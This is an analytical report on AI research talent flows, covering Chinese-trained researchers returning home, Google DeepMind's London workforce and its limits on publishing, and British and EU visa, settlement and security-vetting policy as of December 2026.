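Six years may also be too short. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas* analyses 10,969 researchers with ties to China who have published at the main machine learning conferences, grouped by the year they finished their doctorates. Those who studied abroad tend to return seven to ten years later. Some of the 87 were still students in 2019 and have not yet reached that point.

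Feature articles on returnees can make the movement look larger than it is. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers going back to China. *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (South China Morning Post, 2026) covers about half a year and includes a Nobel Prize winner. But ten is a small number across all fields of science in two countries, and a list of people who left can't show what proportion of scientists they were.

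### Few ever went to Britain or Europe

Only about a tenth of the Chinese-trained authors in MacroPolo's 2019 conference figures were outside the US and China. Sheehan and Zhuang's figures for the same conference put 56% in the US and 37% in China, which leaves 7%, or about a dozen people, for Britain, the rest of Europe and every other country combined. City AM's claim that researchers now stay in China "rather than moving to Britain or Europe" implies that a fair number used to make that move, but these figures suggest that few did.

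These shares give a rough idea of how many researchers Britain and Europe might have lost to DeepSeek. If its 145 home-grown authors had spread across countries as the 2019 conference authors did, about 81 would have been in the US and about ten in all other countries outside China. The real figures would be lower, because some of the 145 label data or work in compliance.

Among authors the Carnegie Endowment studied who had Chinese first degrees and worked outside China, the share working somewhere other than the US rose from 27% in 2022 to 32% in 2025. Those other destinations include Britain and the EU's members, but Singapore, whose universities have grown fast, could account for all of the increase.

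The best test for Britain would be how many Chinese students start computer science doctorates there each year. If that number has held steady while the field has grown, Britain has lost share without losing people. If it has dropped, City AM has a point, although the drop would take several years to appear in the conference counts.

#### Falling Chinese-trained shares of the AI workforce

Interface's data on career profiles do show a decline in the Chinese-trained share of AI workers in Europe. Between April 2024 and September 2025, the share fell from 6.2% to 4.5% in France. It also fell from 10.6% to 7.7% in the US and from 15.3% to 10.8% in Singapore. Interface gives no figure for Britain in its text.

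These falls are suspiciously similar. The share dropped by 27% of its starting value in France and the US, and by 29% in Singapore. If American visa rules and suspicion were driving people out, the US should have lost far more than Singapore, where neither applies. If Chinese companies were drawing people home, the falls should still differ somewhat between a country near China and one on the other side of the world.

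The falls are also too fast. If the American AI workforce had stayed the same size, more than a quarter of its Chinese-trained members would have had to leave in 17 months, while Sheehan and Zhuang found that 13% of their group left in six years. If nobody had left, the workforce would have had to grow by 38%. Some growth is likely, since the Indian-trained share rose from 15.6% to 19.0%, but not 38%. Interface's source changed its coverage between the two dates and may have lost many Chinese-trained people's profiles in every country at once.

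Chinese-trained people may be leaving Europe, but Interface's figures are weak evidence of it, and they don't show whether those who might have come to Europe are choosing China instead.

### Why more researchers stay or return

The growth of Chinese universities probably matters most. In Tech Buzz China's data, 164 researchers finished doctorates in 2015 and 1,480 in 2025. Of the 2025 group, 596 earned their doctorates in China, up from only a few dozen a year in the early 2000s. Of all the researchers with Chinese doctorates, 79% now work in China. Brookings notes that Tsinghua and Peking universities rank among the world's top 20 and that China now awards more science and engineering doctorates than the US.

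DeepSeek also draws on institutions beyond Peking and Tsinghua universities. Zegart and Johnston connect 53 of its authors with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes, 21 with Peking, 16 with Tsinghua, and ten each with Sun Yat-sen and Nanjing.

Many of those who now take doctorates in China might never have had the chance to go abroad, and people still go abroad for them. The other 884 people in the 2025 group took their doctorates outside China or have no location recorded for them.

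Jobs are another reason researchers stay in China. Sheehan and Zhuang write that China offered few opportunities to work at the forefront of AI five or ten years ago. Now researchers can do so without moving across the world and working in a second language. Damien Ma, who led Carnegie's 2026 study, told The News International that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have made the industry "formidable". The attraction is specific to AI, since official youth unemployment in Chinese cities passed 20% in 2023. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and expert judgement, but it fits the timing and agrees with what returnees told The Economist.

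There is less evidence for the effect of state schemes. China promised competitive pay for returning scientists in its 2017 AI strategy, MIT Technology Review reported, and the share of researchers with foreign graduate degrees who had returned more than doubled between 2019 and 2025. But industry jobs also grew over those years, so the rise can't be credited to the schemes alone. The Qiming Plan's salary of about $100,000 is generous for a professor but unlikely to sway someone a leading AI company wants to hire. The schemes also don't explain why so many researchers never leave China.

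Distrust and visa trouble have pushed people away from America in particular. In 2018 the US government began the China Initiative, a campaign to prosecute suspected espionage that often targeted academics. Several high-profile cases collapsed. Interface cites a finding that departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75% after the initiative began. In a 2021 survey quoted by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. In 2020 the US barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering. According to Carnegie's study, the two likely reasons more people stay in China are tighter visa rules and the job market.

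These events came early enough to explain part of the jump in China's retention rate between 2019 and 2022. They seem to have affected newcomers more than those already settled, since 87 of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers stayed throughout. Chinese student arrivals in the US fell another 26% in the latest year Interface covers.

Trouble in America ought to help Britain and Europe at least a little, because a student who can't get an American visa can apply to Edinburgh or Zurich, although Britain also vets some foreign students on security grounds. But better universities and jobs in China reduce the number of people who leave for any country. The shift in destinations since 2022 suggests that both are happening.

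### America still attracts them, and China attracts few foreigners

Carnegie's study counts 30 researchers of Chinese origin in the US for every one of American origin in China, down from 46 in 2022. The ratio compares two groups living abroad and leaves out Chinese researchers who have returned home. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes it as one person making "the reverse move" from America to China for every 30 Chinese researchers in the US, which could be misread to mean that hardly any Chinese researchers go home.

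Carnegie's percentages imply that its 2025 sample has about 1,250 people in the first group and 40 in the second. Some of the 40 could be Chinese citizens who returned after a bachelor's degree in America, because the study classifies people by the country of their first degree.

Ma and Yang also report that the share of researchers working in America who have Chinese first degrees has risen by 4 percentage points since 2022. This is compatible with a sharp fall in the percentage of Chinese-trained researchers who go there, because that group has grown so much. But whether the share rose depends on which 2022 figure is used. Carnegie's numbers show a rise from about 32% to 36%. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives a 2022 figure of 38%, from the Paulson Institute, which ran MacroPolo, and this would make the change a slight fall.

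China has tried to recruit foreigners as well as its own graduates. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that over the past two years China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative research grants. These efforts have had little success so far. Of the roughly 4,170 researchers in Carnegie's sample who work in China, only about 100, or 2% to 3%, took their first degrees elsewhere. The proportion is about 44% in continental Europe and about 65% in the US.

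Carnegie also calculates cumulative net flows, with China losing 1,729 researchers and the US gaining 2,145. The Chinese figure is the number of people in the sample who took first degrees in China minus the number who work there now, so it includes people who left decades ago.

Britain and Europe therefore don't have to compete with China for most of the researchers they might hire. For now, a doctoral student from Bengaluru or Warsaw is very unlikely to choose Beijing and much more likely to choose California. America may become a weaker competitor, but IANS notes that the effects of recent visa restrictions and funding cuts might not show in the data yet, because many of the researchers counted decided where to study years ago.

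## Google DeepMind and what the counts miss in London

Google DeepMind has about 1,200 staff in London, but it has made publishing harder for them since 2025, so a count of papers can miss some of its researchers. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its own AI research team, in 2023. Google DeepMind builds Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and still has its headquarters in London.

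### How many people work there

The figure of 1,200 comes from a union campaign. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that a union would negotiate on behalf of that many London employees if it won a forthcoming vote. Fortune (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) put the number nearer 1,000. Bot Mutiny, summarising a WIRED article, describes these employees as staff in product-focused roles, so the figure may leave out part of the office. The forecasting company FutureSearch cites estimates of 1,000 to 2,000.

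DeepMind's accounts don't settle how many staff it has. According to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, other companies in Alphabet, Google's parent group, employ its whole workforce. Those companies charged DeepMind £1.01 billion for staff that year, according to FutureSearch. That would be about £840,000 a head for 1,200 people, or £505,000 for 2,000. The first figure is high even for AI researchers, so DeepMind may have more than 1,200 staff, unless the bill includes large share awards or work done abroad.

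Google's British arm shrank from 7,422 people to 7,029 in 2024, City AM reported. Both figures include sales and other staff, and Steinhorn writes that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, so most of the cuts were probably outside DeepMind.

Google DeepMind had about 6,000 staff worldwide in 2025, according to Wikipedia, so the 1,200 in London are roughly a fifth of the total. Even if all 1,200 were researchers, they would make up only 3.5% of the AI authors and inventors Zeki counts in Britain.

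### DeepMind's share of British research

DeepMind matters far more among the most cited papers. Research by Paul Nightingale and James Phillips, reported in 2023 by the technology news site Verdict, found that Britain's share of citations to the top 100 recent AI papers was 7.84% with DeepMind and 1.86% without it. DeepMind therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the British total. Verdict also cites a count by Zeta Alpha, a company that makes research software, in which DeepMind wrote 11 of the 16 British papers among the 100 most cited of 2022.

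Country counts on lists this short depend heavily on the database. On Stanford HAI's own list of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022, no country except the US and China has more than seven. Its list for 2024 includes nine from Britain.

Britain's research is also strong outside DeepMind. Times Higher Education's *Collaborate globally to retain strength in AI research, UK urged* (2026) cites data from the publisher Elsevier showing that 26.7% of British AI papers are among the most-cited 10% in the world, against a global average of 18.2%. (The average is above 10% presumably because AI papers attract more citations than papers in most fields.) If the same share held for the 2,747 British papers in Digital Science's data for 2024, Britain would have produced more than 700 highly cited papers that year, too many to have come from one laboratory.

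DeepMind's share of British authors at NeurIPS has probably fallen. Paper Copilot counts 152 DeepMind authors in 2019, about a third of the British total if all of them worked in London. For DeepMind to have kept that share in 2025, about 350 of the 550 authors listed under Google would have had to work in its London office, which is unlikely. If a fifth of them worked there, in line with London's share of DeepMind's staff, they would number about 110, or a tenth of the British total.

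### How publishing less lowers a country's share

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. It had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Under the changes quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI now wait six months before release, and researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the design behind today's language models.

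DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing, as Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recounts. The number of papers it has held back isn't public, but the way a held paper changes the national figures is simple:

1. A team in London finishes a paper in April, in time for the NeurIPS deadline in May.
2. DeepMind decides that the paper is strategic and holds it for six months, so the team misses the deadline.
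3. By the following May the results are a year old. The team may submit them then, publish them somewhere else or drop them.
4. An analyst counts the authors at the December conference. Britain has one fewer first author, and members of the team with no other paper there disappear from the count.
5. The analyst divides by a world total that has hardly changed, so Britain's share falls, even though the whole team still works in London.

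A six-month delay on its own would mostly lower the count for one year, because after that, papers held over from the previous year would replace those still waiting. Papers that DeepMind never releases would lower the count permanently.

The Economist's count of first authors can show the size of the effect. Suppose company laboratories had held back another 30 papers with first authors in Britain and 100 with first authors in the US, while Chinese institutions had published just as they did.

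| | First authors, actual | Share | First authors, with 130 papers held back | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,152 | 37.3% | 2,152 | 38.2% |
| United States | 1,810 | 31.4% | 1,710 | 30.4% |
| Britain | 230 | 4.0% | 200 | 3.6% |

Britain loses about 11% of its share, compared with 3% for the US, although the US loses more papers. A small country with one big company laboratory is more affected by that laboratory's rules. China's share rises even though it has no additional papers.

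Thirty withheld papers is probably a high guess. If DeepMind's London staff supply a tenth of Britain's first authors, they published about 23 papers in 2025, and holding back another 30 would mean withholding more than half of their work. The limits also came too late to explain most of Britain's decline. Britain's share of authors from the eight largest countries had already fallen from 8.4% in 2019 to 5.5% in 2023.

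Companies may have begun withholding research earlier than the reports of DeepMind's new rules suggest. In Stanford HAI's lists of the 100 most-cited papers, the number written by industry alone fell from 19 for 2022 to six for 2024. Google still tied with Stanford University for first place in 2024, with seven papers each, but at least one of Google's must have been written with a university or another partner outside industry.

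DeepMind's contracts can also remove people from the count. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that some senior researchers who resign must spend a year on paid leave before joining a rival. They may publish nothing that year even though they still live in London.

### One notable British model

The AI Index credits Britain with one notable AI model in 2025. France has Europe's only other one, while the US has 50, China 30 and South Korea five. Stanford HAI takes these figures from Epoch AI, a research group that selects models by hand for reasons such as record performance, historical importance or many citations.

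Stanford HAI credits a country with a model when anyone who wrote the model's paper works at an institution there, so a model can count once for each of several countries.

This rule ought to favour Britain, since one author in London among hundreds in California would add a full model to Britain's total. Google produced 12 of the 95 notable models of 2025. If each had an author in London, and the database treated DeepMind as a British institution, Britain's total could be as high as 13.

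The actual total of one suggests that the database records most of DeepMind's authors as working for Google in the US. This is easy to do, because papers on large commercial models often name the company but no city. Stanford HAI's table of organisations also lists DeepMind's work under Google. That table is separate from the country count, so the label doesn't by itself lower Britain's total, but readers can't use the table to find DeepMind's models and add them back.

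The same table counts DeepMind's work as Google's, so it credits little to Britain. Among the 20 organisations with the most notable models since 2014, Google is first with 191, and the University of Oxford, with 17, is the only European institution. Some of the 191 came from London, including AlphaGo, which beat the world champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016.

Paper counts miss work in papers held back from publication, and model counts credit publicly visible British work to another country. Both errors make Britain look weaker than it is. The model count still shows where the companies that control these models are based, and few of them are in Europe.

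### Leaving DeepMind without leaving London

In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of all the hires by ten AI companies across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Nolan reports these figures from Zeki, the company behind Stanford HAI's migration data. Zeki analysed 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at the ten companies.

The number of people it hires there has probably fallen too. Zeki found that industry hiring grew by 23% a year. If that held in this region for three years, total hiring rose by 86%, and DeepMind's hires fell by about 30%.

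DeepMind is still growing. Worldwide, it hired about two people for every one who left in the third quarter of 2026, down from 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Its research and engineering staff has grown by about 27% a year since 2022. OpenAI's has grown by 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%, though both started much smaller.

Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. All three are American companies, but joining one doesn't necessarily mean moving to America. FutureSearch reports that Anthropic is preparing space for 800 people in London, equal to two-thirds of DeepMind's known staff there, and that OpenAI is expanding its London research hub. Anthropic may take years to fill that space. If it filled it entirely with people from DeepMind, Britain would have no more researchers than before.

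Some of the jobs have stayed in Europe. According to Zeki, the companies that gained most from DeepMind's falling share in the region were Anthropic and Mistral AI, a Paris company that former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in 2023. Britain loses a researcher to the EU when someone moves from London to Mistral in Paris. DeepMind also has research centres in France, Germany and Switzerland, so Zeki's regional figure doesn't show whether a researcher left London, Paris or Zurich.

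David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years and started Ineffable Intelligence in London with $1.1 billion from investors. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo with Silver, had left in 2024 to found Reflection AI with Misha Laskin, another DeepMind researcher. In August 2026 Oriol Vinyals left with three senior colleagues, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to start Discovery Loop. John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. He went to Anthropic in June, and two more AlphaFold researchers followed.

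These departures affect what the laboratory can do, but they hardly change Britain's numbers. Zeki found that 13 of the main AlphaFold paper's 29 named authors have left DeepMind, or about 11% a year since the paper appeared in 2021, which doesn't look like a mass exodus. News reports also concentrate on famous people and seldom mention where they will live next.

### Whose researchers are they?

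One view is that people who work in London are part of Britain's research capacity, whoever pays them. Google DeepMind (2025) made a version of this argument about itself when it announced that it would open its first automated laboratory, for materials research, in Britain in 2026. It wrote that almost 190,000 researchers in the country had used AlphaFold. Fortune (2025) reported that a partnership with the government also gives British scientists priority access to several of the company's tools. Geraint Rees, a neuroscientist at University College London, argued in City AM in January 2026 that the area around King's Cross and Euston could become Britain's Kendall Square, the district beside the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where research companies cluster.

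Google keeps investing in the area. Its new British headquarters, Platform 37, opened there in July 2026. The name refers to a famous move by AlphaGo, according to UK20's newsletter article *The new Square Mile*. In November, Alessi (2026) announced in *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross* that Google planned to buy another building nearby. Silver's company is perhaps better evidence for this view, because it shows that a researcher's skills can stay in London after the job at Google ends.

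Tony Blair, the former prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, took the opposite view in a joint 2023 report. They wrote that Britain was "overly dependent on a single US-owned and funded entity", Google DeepMind, and proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel to research and test safe AI.

DeepMind's accounts support their description. All of its £1,325 million turnover in 2024 came from other Alphabet companies, which paid it for research and development, and it relies on a promise of financial support from Google. It made a profit of £174 million, but that is a poor measure of what its work is worth, since its only customers belong to the same group. The profits from selling Gemini go to Google.

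Control of DeepMind has moved further from London since Blair and Hague wrote. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that Hassabis has stepped back from running DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who moved to California within the past year, now runs it, and control of Gemini moved with him. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography, reports that Hassabis and Suleyman had earlier obtained a $1 billion pledge from the investor Reid Hoffman to make DeepMind independent, and that lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years without success.

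Koopman (2026) reports in *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI* that Mike Bracken, who founded the British government's website GOV.UK, fears that companies and public services are gradually handing control of important systems to foreign suppliers. More researchers in London wouldn't fix that, because a British hospital that uses Gemini has to license it from Google even if Londoners built it.

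A British-owned alternative would be hard to fund. Blair and Hague noted that the £100 million the government first set aside for its AI taskforce was less than a tenth of DeepMind's annual budget. Axios describes Google's money as DeepMind's biggest advantage, since its rivals have to raise their own. A national laboratory would also recruit from the same small group of people as DeepMind. Hiring 300 of DeepMind's researchers would give Britain more control over their work without increasing the number of researchers in the country.

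The first view is the right one for measuring Britain's share of researchers, because every count by country of work is meant to record where people are. But ownership affects how much the rest of the country gains from having them there. When DeepMind publishes less, a start-up in Manchester learns less from it. DeepMind also cut its donations and sponsorships to universities from £14.4 million in 2023 to £3.9 million in 2024, and British ministers had no power to change that decision.

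Supporters of the union at DeepMind want the right to refuse work on some military projects, and Steinhorn writes that they have leverage because researchers with their skills are hard to replace. Managers have been reluctant to oppose the union too strongly, especially since Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher, publicly criticised the company's military contracts. Employees say DeepMind's legal position is that a union could bargain over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts staff work on.

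## British and EU policies to attract and keep researchers

Since 2025 Britain and the EU have both announced funding to train researchers, attract them from abroad and keep them. Several of Britain's immigration rules work against these aims, and they affect far more people than the funding does. A researcher who moves to Britain with a partner and two children can pay about £21,000 in visa charges before the family arrives, compared with about £450 for the same move to Germany.

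### The Global Talent visa and what it costs

Britain's main route for leading researchers is the Global Talent visa, which opened in 2020. Applicants don't need a job offer, but most need either an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society or a grant or post paid for by a recognised research funder. Once in Britain, they can change employer or start a company without Home Office permission, and most researchers can apply for permanent residence after three years.

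The British visa's weakness is its price. Each family member pays an application fee and a yearly surcharge for using the National Health Service, with every year's surcharge due at the start. The table shows the British fees set in April 2025 for a five-year visa, and Germany's standard charges for a long-stay visa and a first residence permit.

| Family of four | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
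| Visa or application fees | £3,064 | €225 |
| Residence permits | none | €300 |
| Health surcharge, two adults | £10,350 | none |
| Health surcharge, two children | £7,760 | none |
| Total | £21,174 | €525 (about £450) |

The surcharge makes up about 86% of the British total, so a later change to the application fee would have little effect on that total. A three-year visa would bring it down to about £13,900.

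Employees in Germany pay for health care through monthly deductions of about 8.5% of salary, up to a ceiling. But people who move to Britain pay the surcharge on top of the taxes that fund the health service, and they need the money for it before their first payday. For a postdoc on £42,000, £21,000 is more than seven months' take-home pay. A company laboratory can easily cover that, and some universities do, so the cost falls hardest on junior researchers whose employers won't pay. In January 2026 the government said it would reimburse fees for selected recruits in fields such as AI, but this helps only a few people.

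The government has also made the visa easier to get. According to the October 2026 Budget, reproduced in Electronic Immigration Network's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe’s ‘most pro-business migration system’*, more than 100 research-intensive businesses can now support applicants through the funder route. This could suit an AI company that wants to hire a scientist without sponsoring a normal work visa. The Budget also extends the High Potential Individual visa, a short visa for recent graduates of leading foreign universities, to the world's top 150 institutions. Tsinghua and Peking graduates already qualified, and neither change lowers the surcharge.

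### The Taskforce, the Fund and the fellowships

In June 2025 the British government set up a Global Talent Taskforce to attract individual researchers and entrepreneurs and remove obstacles to their moving. According to the Budget, the taskforce found several obstacles, including the tax treatment of people who invest through American companies. This may well matter to founders who hold shares in such companies, but its effect on the number of researchers is hard to estimate.

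The Global Talent Fund, announced at the same time, provides £54 million over five years for 12 universities and research institutes to bring in 60 to 80 people, counting both senior researchers and their team members. That is £675,000 to £900,000 per person. The money covers research, moving costs and visas, so these recruits do not pay the costs shown in the table.

*After Trump's re-election, these U.S. scientists found jobs in the U.K* (Hamilton, 2026) describes three researchers who are moving to Britain. Ron Mangun, who studies attention, and his partner Tamara Swaab, who studies language in the brain, are leaving the University of California, Davis, for Birmingham. Mangun has a grant from the Fund. Megan Peters, a cognitive scientist, is moving to University College London, which expects two more senior recruits. Peters accepted a pay cut, and it helped that her partner, an aerospace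 engineer, could find work in London.

These are gains for Britain, but none of the three named scientists works mainly on AI. American AI researchers also have less reason to leave than neuroscientists do, because companies fund much of their field, and federal grant cuts don't affect that funding. Hamilton cites an analysis by the journal Nature that found scientists in the US sent nearly a third more applications for jobs abroad in early 2025 than a year before. In a Nature survey of more than 1,600 scientists, 75% were considering leaving. Readers who were thinking of leaving were probably more likely to answer, and most people who consider emigrating stay. The migration data for AI authors and inventors show no rush to Britain.

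Britain's AI-specific schemes are also small. The Turing AI Fellowships, which pay for established researchers and their teams, have supported a few dozen people at most since 2019. The Spärck AI scholarships will pay for 100 master's students over four years, but any who become researchers will take years to appear in counts of authors.

In 2023 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, announced £117 million for 12 centres that train doctoral students in AI. UKRI's other centres of this type take about 60 students each. At that size, the 12 would train a little over 700 people. That is about ten times as many as the Global Talent Fund will bring in, for about twice the money. Up to 30% of the funded places can go to students from abroad.

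Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) argues that talent is Britain's best AI strategy, since it can't match American or Chinese spending on chips and data centres. One reason it gives is that AI researchers often stay in the country where they took their degree. MacroPolo's figures support this for the US and China, but nobody has published an equivalent figure for Britain. Even if only half of the 700 stayed, the centres would add several times as many researchers as the Fund. Chatham House also says that founders struggle to raise money in Britain, and visas and scholarships won't solve that problem.

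### Earned settlement

Settlement, also called indefinite leave to remain, is the right to live in Britain permanently and work in any job. Most migrants who come to work can now apply after five years. On 2 November 2026 the government confirmed that it will double the standard wait to ten years, with shorter waits for people who earn more or do certain public service jobs. The Home Office estimates in *Home Secretary unveils new rules for migrants settling in the UK* (2026) that over 500,000 people will wait longer than five years.

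The plan covers nearly everyone who doesn't yet have settlement, including those who came to Britain expecting a five-year wait. The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Earned Settlement FAQs* sets out the shorter routes that matter to researchers:

- Three years for anyone who has earned at least £125,141 in three of the last four years.
- Three years for a "highest talent" group, which seems to mean some or all holders of the Global Talent visa.
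- Five years for anyone who has earned at least £50,271 in three of the last five years.

The rules do not exempt researchers as a group. Doctors, nurses and teachers in public service who arrived before 12 May 2025 keep a five-year wait, but Salmon (2026) reports in *How earned settlement will affect UK research* that the definition of public service mostly excludes university and research staff. How long a researcher waits depends heavily on their pay and visa.

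| Researcher | Wait under current rules | Wait under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Company researcher, £150,000, Skilled Worker visa | 5 years | 3 years |
| Lecturer, £55,000, Skilled Worker visa | 5 years | 5 years |
| Postdoc, £42,000, Skilled Worker visa | 5 years | 10 years |
| Postdoc, £42,000, Global Talent visa | 3 years | probably 3 years |

The plan is an improvement for London's industrial laboratories. DeepMind pays well enough that most of its researchers probably earn enough for the three-year route whatever visa they hold. Universities do worse, because many postdocs earn less than £50,271. Depending on their visas, one postdoc could wait three years and another in the same laboratory, on the same pay, could wait ten.

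That gives junior researchers a strong reason to switch to the Global Talent visa, and many of those working on publicly funded grants could do so. The damage to research may therefore be smaller than the ten-year figure suggests, if universities tell them about the option and the government keeps the three-year route open to them.

#### Students who stay

Britain will also close its long-residence route to settlement, Kingsley Napley confirms. Under current rules, anyone who has lived in Britain lawfully for ten years, on almost any mix of visas, can apply. The closure will affect people who studied in Britain, because years on a student visa count towards those ten years but not towards settlement on a work route.

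A student might come from Shanghai at 18, spend three years on a first degree and four on a doctorate, then take a postdoc on a Skilled Worker visa. Under current rules she can apply for settlement at 28. Under the plan, her ten-year wait would start with the postdoc at 25, so she couldn't apply until 35 unless her pay rose or she got a Global Talent visa. This is presumably why overseas students called the change "disastrous" for British research in *Years of studying ‘now feel meaningless’, overseas students say* (Times Higher Education, 2026). They have a stake in the outcome, but the seven-year delay is real and would affect people Britain has already trained.

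Waiting five more years for permanent residence on a Skilled Worker visa would cost each adult about £6,900 in visa fees and health surcharge at 2025 rates, and a family of four about £25,000. In Germany, holders of the EU Blue Card, a work permit for graduates, can get permanent residence after 21 months if they speak intermediate German, or 27 months if they speak only a little. The Home Office says that Britain will have Europe's most "business friendly" migration system for the highly skilled, which may be true for someone on £130,000 but is hard to defend for a postdoc.

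#### What changed, and the position in December 2026

The government softened its first proposals in two ways that help research staff. In 2025 it had planned to assess a migrant's partner separately, so a scientist might have settled after three years and her husband after ten. Now a partner who arrives with the main applicant can settle at the same time. The migration minister also confirms, in correspondence published in the Home Affairs Committee's *Routes to Settlement* (2026), that the government has dropped a 15-year wait for people in jobs below degree level, which could have applied to some laboratory technicians.

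The biggest uncertainty is the Global Talent visa. Salmon notes that the plan left the "highest talent" group undefined until the Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the government, had reviewed the visa. The committee published its *Talent routes review* (2026) on 17 November. It recommended abolishing the Innovator Founder visa, another three-year route, because the businesses it brought in had performed poorly, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Migration Advisory Committee recommends abolishing Innovator Founder visa over poor business performance*. Ministers still have to decide who belongs to the "highest talent" group.

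None of this was law in early December. Right to Remain, a charity that opposes the changes, expects the first rules in December, to take effect in January 2027, and more changes through 2028 (*Making sense of the government's earned settlement plans*, 2026). Kingsley Napley thinks the first rules could take effect as late as April, and expects a court challenge. Parliament can reject changes to immigration rules, but in practice it never does. The chair of the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee asked for more scrutiny than that process provides, and for evidence on recruitment and retention, in a letter dated 3 December (*Earned Settlement*, 2026).

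### For and against a longer wait

Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, argues for the plan mostly on grounds of fairness. In *Earned settlement*, Mahmood (2026) told Parliament that settlement brings access to the welfare state and has so far depended almost entirely on time spent in the country. She argued that people will pay for shared public services only if they believe that everyone contributes. On this view, voters' trust in the system also allows Britain to stay open to scientists. The plan does spare most of the field's top people.

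Delaying settlement also saves money if settled migrants on low pay claim benefits, and the Home Office expects to save billions. This argument is weaker for researchers, because few people with doctorates spend long on benefits, and many postdocs who earn £42,000 at 30 will earn much more at 40.

The minister also said in reply to the Home Affairs Committee that most of those affected can stay in Britain while they wait. That is a fair point about people in permanent jobs, but postdocs usually have contracts of two or three years, and their right to stay depends on finding the next sponsor in time. A ten-year wait could mean four or five gaps between contracts. The government promised in the Budget to give the most highly skilled sponsored workers up to six months to find a new job, which would help those who qualify.

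Jonathan Portes, an economist at King's College London, argues for more openness to skilled migration. In *Written evidence submitted by Professor Jonathan Portes*, he says that it brings large economic and fiscal benefits, and that there is much weaker evidence than ministers claim that restricting it leads employers to train more residents. He also notes that grants of work visas, including those for family members, fell by 62% between their 2023 peak and the year to June 2026. Care workers account for much of the rise to that peak and the fall since, so the figure isn't evidence of a collapse in research recruitment, but it does weaken the case for restricting migration urgently.

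The best evidence on how many researchers would leave or never come is IFF Research's *Earned Settlement findings report* (2026), based on a survey of 4,728 current and former visa holders conducted for the government. Among those on routes to settlement, 98% knew about settlement and most had considered it. Of those who had thought about it before arriving, 77% said it influenced their decision to come, compared with 35% overall.

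The prospect of settlement matters to many migrants, but it was not a reason for most of them to come. The survey ran while newspapers were covering the proposals heavily, and people who felt threatened by them were probably more likely to respond. It also reached only people who had already chosen Britain, so it missed anyone who looked at the rules and went elsewhere. The evidence so far suggests some harm to university recruitment, but the size of that harm is unknown.

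Another Budget measure may add to the problem. From spring 2027, the minimum salary at which employers can sponsor skilled workers will fall from the median wage for each occupation to the 25th percentile. A start-up in Leeds could then afford to sponsor a machine learning engineer on £40,000. But that engineer would face the ten-year wait, which would make people recruited on such salaries harder to keep.

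### Security vetting of foreign researchers

Some foreign students and researchers need clearance under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they can apply for a British visa. The Foreign Office checks whether their work could help another country build advanced weapons. The scheme began in 2007 for postgraduate students and covers subjects including computer science and AI. It applies to Chinese and Indian citizens, but citizens of the EU, the US, Japan and several other allied countries are exempt.

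Refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022, according to figures obtained by the Guardian. Some of the increase came because the government widened the checks to cover conventional military technology in 2020 and employed researchers, as well as students, in 2021. Britain's attitude to scientific work with China also hardened in those years, which probably explains a good part of the rest.

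These totals cover every subject, so they don't show how many Chinese AI researchers were turned away. If a tenth of the 2022 refusals were in AI, that would be about 110 people, more than Britain's net gain of 62 AI authors and inventors in 2025. This comparison is rough because many of those refused would have gone home after their degrees. The totals also exclude people who gave up while waiting. A decision takes at least six weeks, and a student with an offer from Singapore may accept it before then.

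The security concerns still deserve weight. The Chinese government openly encourages civilian laboratories to share technology with its armed forces, and several Chinese universities have close military ties. In 2022, Imperial College London decided to close two research centres sponsored by Chinese aerospace and defence companies. In 2024, MI5, the domestic security service, warned university leaders that foreign states were targeting their research. The risk remains even though most academic AI research is public, because doctoral students see code, data and failed experiments that never appear in papers.

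Nobody outside government can judge whether the checks pick out the right people. If one refusal in 100 stops a serious transfer of weapons technology, ministers may think the other 99 are justified, but a university that lost a promising student would disagree. Publishing refusals by subject and nationality would at least show how many people are turned away, and from which fields and countries.

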